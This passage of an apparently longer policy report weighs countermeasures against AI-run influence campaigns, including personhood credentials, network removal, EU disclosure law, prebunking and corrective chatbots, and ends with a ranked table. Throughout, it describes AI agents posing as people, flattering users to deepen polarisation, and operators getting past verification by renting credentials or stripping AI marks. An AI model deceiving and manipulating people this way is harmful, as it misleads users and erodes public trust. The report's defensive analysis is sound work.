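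Limiting how often new accounts can reply may do little against networks that post only replies. The Clemson accounts averaged about 190 posts each between January and mid-September 2024, or less than one a day. A limit of five replies a day would hardly have affected them, though it would have frustrated newcomers in lively conversations. A waiting period for new accounts would delay a campaign, but an operator can plan ahead or steal old accounts, as the second Green Cicada network did. It would also silence people who join a platform because something has just happened to them. Nobody seems to have tested either rule against a real influence operation.

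Reddit instead checks only accounts that behave like bots. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these accounts must show that a person is present, using a method such as Face ID or a passkey (a login stored on the user's device). Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. The main advantage is that most honest users will never see the check. But a passkey shows only that somebody can unlock a device, and the same employee could probably do that for many accounts. Reddit also allows people to write posts with AI unless a forum's moderators forbid it, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*. The Zurich researchers, who reviewed every AI-written comment before posting it, could presumably have passed the check.

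### Proving personhood without a name

A stronger check would show that each account belongs to a different person. Showing ID does this but tells the platform who everyone is. The personhood credential that Adler and colleagues describe is meant to prove that someone is a real person, and has not already signed up, without naming them. One common design works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a tax office, which checks that they exist and have not enrolled before. The check relies on something physical, such as a passport or a visit in person.
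2. The person's phone creates a secret number. The issuer certifies it with a digital signature, without seeing the number itself.
3. When the person joins a website, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of cryptography that shows the phone holds a certified secret without revealing which one.
4. The phone also computes a pseudonym from the secret and the website's name, using a function that is practically impossible to run backwards:

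   pseudonym = F(secret, website)

5. If the person tries to join again, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the website can refuse. Another website gets a different pseudonym, so the two cannot match their records.
6. The credential expires after a while, and the person has to renew it.

The issuer knows who enrolled but not where they use the credential. The website can confirm that a new user is a person without identifying them. Anyone it bans cannot rejoin under a new name with the same credential.

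Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist, so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person. This also raises the number of accounts an operator can verify:

most accounts = people × issuers the website accepts × accounts allowed per credential

With three issuers and one account per credential, the Clemson network would have needed 229 people. That would be a serious obstacle for a lone programmer but not for an organisation like the Internet Research Agency, whose 600 employees could have verified 1,800 accounts. A hostile state might also issue credentials to people who don't exist, if websites accepted it as an issuer.

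The credential would hinder sycophantic agents less than spam networks because the agents need fewer accounts. If each account had 50 friends, an operation with a thousand friendships would need 20 accounts and seven people to verify them. The credential limits how many accounts an operator can run, but it does not limit how many conversations each account can hold. It also cannot show who is typing, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify an account and then hand it to an AI agent.

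People could also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for bots, to appear if a website lets each credential verify many accounts. Limits on accounts per credential and regular renewal make renting harder, but someone who needs the money could still renew a credential for a client, and an employer or a violent partner could force someone to do it.

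These credentials could seriously harm honest users. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on government ID would initially exclude many of them. A government could withhold credentials from its critics. People may distrust the cryptography even if it is sound, and say less online as a result. Readers may start to dismiss anyone without a credential. Websites can still track visitors by other means, and a dishonest one could claim to need a photo of a visitor's passport to renew the credential. Schroeder and colleagues add that thieves can hijack verified accounts.

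Making the credential optional would avoid some of these problems. A platform could label or promote verified accounts without restricting the others. But an unverified agent could still reply to people and befriend them, and the label would protect them only if they noticed it was missing and cared. No study covered here has measured whether personhood credentials reduce influence operations on a real platform.

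### Removing networks and their income

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously run detectors for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, with outside audits of the results. Networks would then risk losing their accounts and audiences. Because the detectors rely on behaviour, nobody has to decide which opinions are true. This is useful against sycophantic agents, whose messages may contain nothing false.

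The best evidence for such enforcement comes from networks that platforms removed early. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that the accounts posting about data centres made only two or three posts each before X suspended them. Linvill found that at least 59 of them got no engagement and thinks X probably removed them before they could attract followers. This evidence lacks a comparison group, and the Clemson network got few reactions even though X left it up, so early removal may not explain the low engagement. Even so, suspending accounts after two or three posts prevents them from befriending users.

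Detectors' mistakes harm honest users, especially those who organise. Members of a union or a church who all post about the same vote are coordinating, so they will look coordinated to a detector. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms tell people promptly when a detector flags their account, so that they can contest errors. They also propose "AI shields", which would let users hide or move down posts that look like the work of a swarm. These measures are gentler than a ban, but attackers could file false reports to get real people's posts labelled.

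Platforms may not want to search thoroughly for fake accounts, since these inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want to change what platforms and operators earn. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, discount fake engagement when ranking posts or sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Advertisers and app stores could drop platforms that refused.

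Cutting off payment should work best against people who run fake accounts for a share of advertising revenue. It would do little to stop a police unit or a political client, who pay for influence and don't expect the posts to make money. It should have some effect on firms that sell influence, because their clients might stop paying if fake likes no longer moved a post up the feed. Fake engagement is cheap enough to make the market worth attacking, and the University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. But a rival could buy fake engagement for an honest creator's posts to get that creator's income cut off. Nobody has shown that these proposals reduce political manipulation.

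The AI Influence Observatory is also a proposal. Schroeder and colleagues describe a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical signals with reports from journalists and whistleblowers, and publish verified accounts of what happened, which regulators could then act on. This would help when no single company has all the evidence. But it would depend on companies sharing data, and searching private messages for evidence would greatly reduce everyone's privacy.

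### Disclosure duties and platform law

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, although an amending regulation had postponed other parts of the Act a few days earlier, according to the law firm Cobalt. Makers of AI systems that talk to people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Those already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). People who use AI to make deepfakes, or to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest, must disclose this. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover,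 whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

The Act exempts many free and open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so someone who builds a fake voter from a free model has the same legal duties as a company. A covert operator is unlikely to comply, because disclosing that an account is a machine would expose it. An operator can also remove or disable the marks a model puts on its output. The law could still affect an advertising agency with offices and customers in Europe if it were caught, but would be much harder to enforce against an operator in Moscow.

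Even honest disclosure might not protect people much. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, labelling advice about a personal quarrel as AI-written made people less willing to return for more but did not significantly weaken its effect. A label might therefore lead people to stop talking to an agent sooner without reducing the effect of each conversation.

American state laws leave larger gaps. California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, bans using a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The ban may not cover an operator who wants people to despise their neighbours but doesn't care how they vote. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all not the work of a person, so an operator who approves each message could argue that it does not apply. Utah's 2024 law on AI disclosure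 mostly concerns members of regulated professions and businesses that deal with consumers.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a better chance of affecting covert operators because it regulates the platforms. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including those from fake or automated accounts, or face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Since October 2025, approved researchers can also request internal data to study these risks. These duties apply whichever model an operator uses. The law has had some enforcement. The Commission's fine against X covered the sale of badges and failures to give researchers access to public data. It is unknown whether the law has reduced influence operations.

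The US federal government began cutting back its work against foreign influence campaigns in 2025. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, and in August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to shrink the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials argued that some of this work had turned into censorship of Americans. But the cuts removed people who could combine secret intelligence with tips from companies and tell the public when a suspected foreign campaign was not one.

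### Warning people and correcting them

Prebunking means teaching people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about tricks such as scapegoating, emotional language and false choices between two extremes. When they showed some of these videos as advertisements on YouTube, viewers' ability to recognise the trick rose by about 5 percent within a day. Polarization campaigns use the same tricks, so this evidence is relevant, but people who recognise scapegoating in a quiz may not resist it in an argument. Maertens and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that the effects of videos and written warnings can last a month, and that reminders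 help.

Such training may also make people suspicious of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of prebunking games and found that players became more likely to call any story false, but no better at telling true news from false. If warnings about AI friends had a similar effect, people might distrust human strangers who agree with them.

Platforms can also notify people afterwards that they interacted with a campaign's accounts. In 2018 Twitter contacted about 1.4 million users who had followed Internet Research Agency accounts or engaged with their posts. Twitter does not appear to have tested whether the notices changed anyone's views. A notice might embarrass people into reconsidering, or they might decide that the account was right regardless of who ran it. Privacy is a smaller concern here, since the platform already has records of who talked to whom.

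Chatbots that argue against false beliefs have the largest measured effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Some discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to answer their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the drop had not faded two months later. By contrast, the changes in hostility that Kim and colleagues measured had disappeared after about a month.

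It is hard to get people to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation to advertise and run theirs. At that rate, reaching 50,000 people would cost $184,000, about 75 times the estimated cost of the Clemson network. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that defensive AI agents could deliver labelled counter-messages to communities under attack. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of the countermeasures, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent.

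None of these studies tried to undo the effects of a flattering agent. The conspiracy experiments corrected claims that evidence could disprove, whereas an agent that tells someone "you're right to be angry" makes no such claim. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues come closer, since they included chatbots that challenged people's views or agreed with them while posing as opponents, but neither team exposed people to a flattering agent first.

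Warning people that fake accounts agree with everyone might help, although suspicion did not fully protect the simulated users in the study by Chandra and colleagues. An experiment could test this by warning some people, letting them talk to such an account for several weeks, and then measuring both their opinions and their feelings towards the other side.

### When real critics are called bots

Exposing a campaign can also do harm, as the dispute over American data centres shows. In 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against the approval of a 40,000-acre project. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) reports that the project's lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. O'Leary later admitted he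 had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum also said that "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the opposition (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). In June, Republican lawmakers asked the FBI to investigate whether the opposition was a Chinese influence campaign (Collins, 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). The FBI had lost its task force on foreign influence 16 months earlier.

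Chinese accounts did exist, and OpenAI had banned the people behind some of them. But the accusers concluded from some fake accounts that the opposition itself was fake, which the evidence does not support. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre near them, but opposition had reached 71 percent by May 2026. The posts cannot have caused this swing if nobody read them, and Stan quotes Linvill as saying of the X accounts, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

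X's announcement about those accounts had 3.2 million views within days. Far more people heard that Chinese bots were attacking data centres than saw the bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because it makes people doubt everyone they meet online. An operator trying to divide Americans could be pleased to see one side dismiss the other as foreign agents, even if its own posts had failed.

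Careful researchers can contribute to this too. Alethea published an analysis of foreign accounts and state media that amplified criticism of data centres. Richards found no factual errors in it but pointed out that most of the amplified material repeated accurate work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea replied that it had not tried to measure impact, yet its analysis warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition" if the activity went unchecked. A reader could easily conclude that foreigners had caused the opposition.

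The damage may last longer than any one dispute. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of Schroeder's co-authors, says in UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* that people will probably trust unknown voices less, which could help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to spread. No study covered here has measured how much false accusations increase hostility, but companies could cheaply reduce the risk by publishing how many real people saw a network's posts and stating when a campaign joined an existing argument.

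### Ranking the measures

The measures with the strongest experimental support counter false beliefs and familiar manipulation techniques, but a sycophantic agent may need neither. Removing networks of accounts has weaker evidence but suits the threat better, because it can end an agent's friendship with a user regardless of what the agent says or which model it runs on. Early removal combined with a limit on accounts per phone number looks like the most sensible starting point for a platform. Personhood credentials deserve trials but should not yet be a general requirement, because of the people they could exclude. The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that each achieves its immediate aim, which in most cases is different from stopping polarization.

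| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Reach over private open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrective chatbots | Randomised experiments; effect lasts two months | Any model, but only people who agree to talk |
| 2 | Prebunking | Randomised experiments and a YouTube trial; small effects | Any model; untested against flattery |
| 3 | Removing coordinated networks | Real cases without comparison groups | High, if the platform finds the accounts |
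| 4 | Phone checks and limits on sharing numbers | Market prices and a cost model | High, but cheap to get around |
| 5 | Paid verification and reply limits | Mostly cost arithmetic | High for fees; low for reply limits |
| 6 | Personhood credentials | Design arguments; no trial against campaigns | High for spam; lower for agents with few accounts |
| 7 | Cutting off payment; the Observatory | Proposals only | Any model; payment matters mainly to commercial operators |
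| 8 | Notices to exposed users | Used at scale, effect unknown | Any model, after detection |
| 9 | Bot disclosure laws | In force; no evidence that covert operators comply | Very low |
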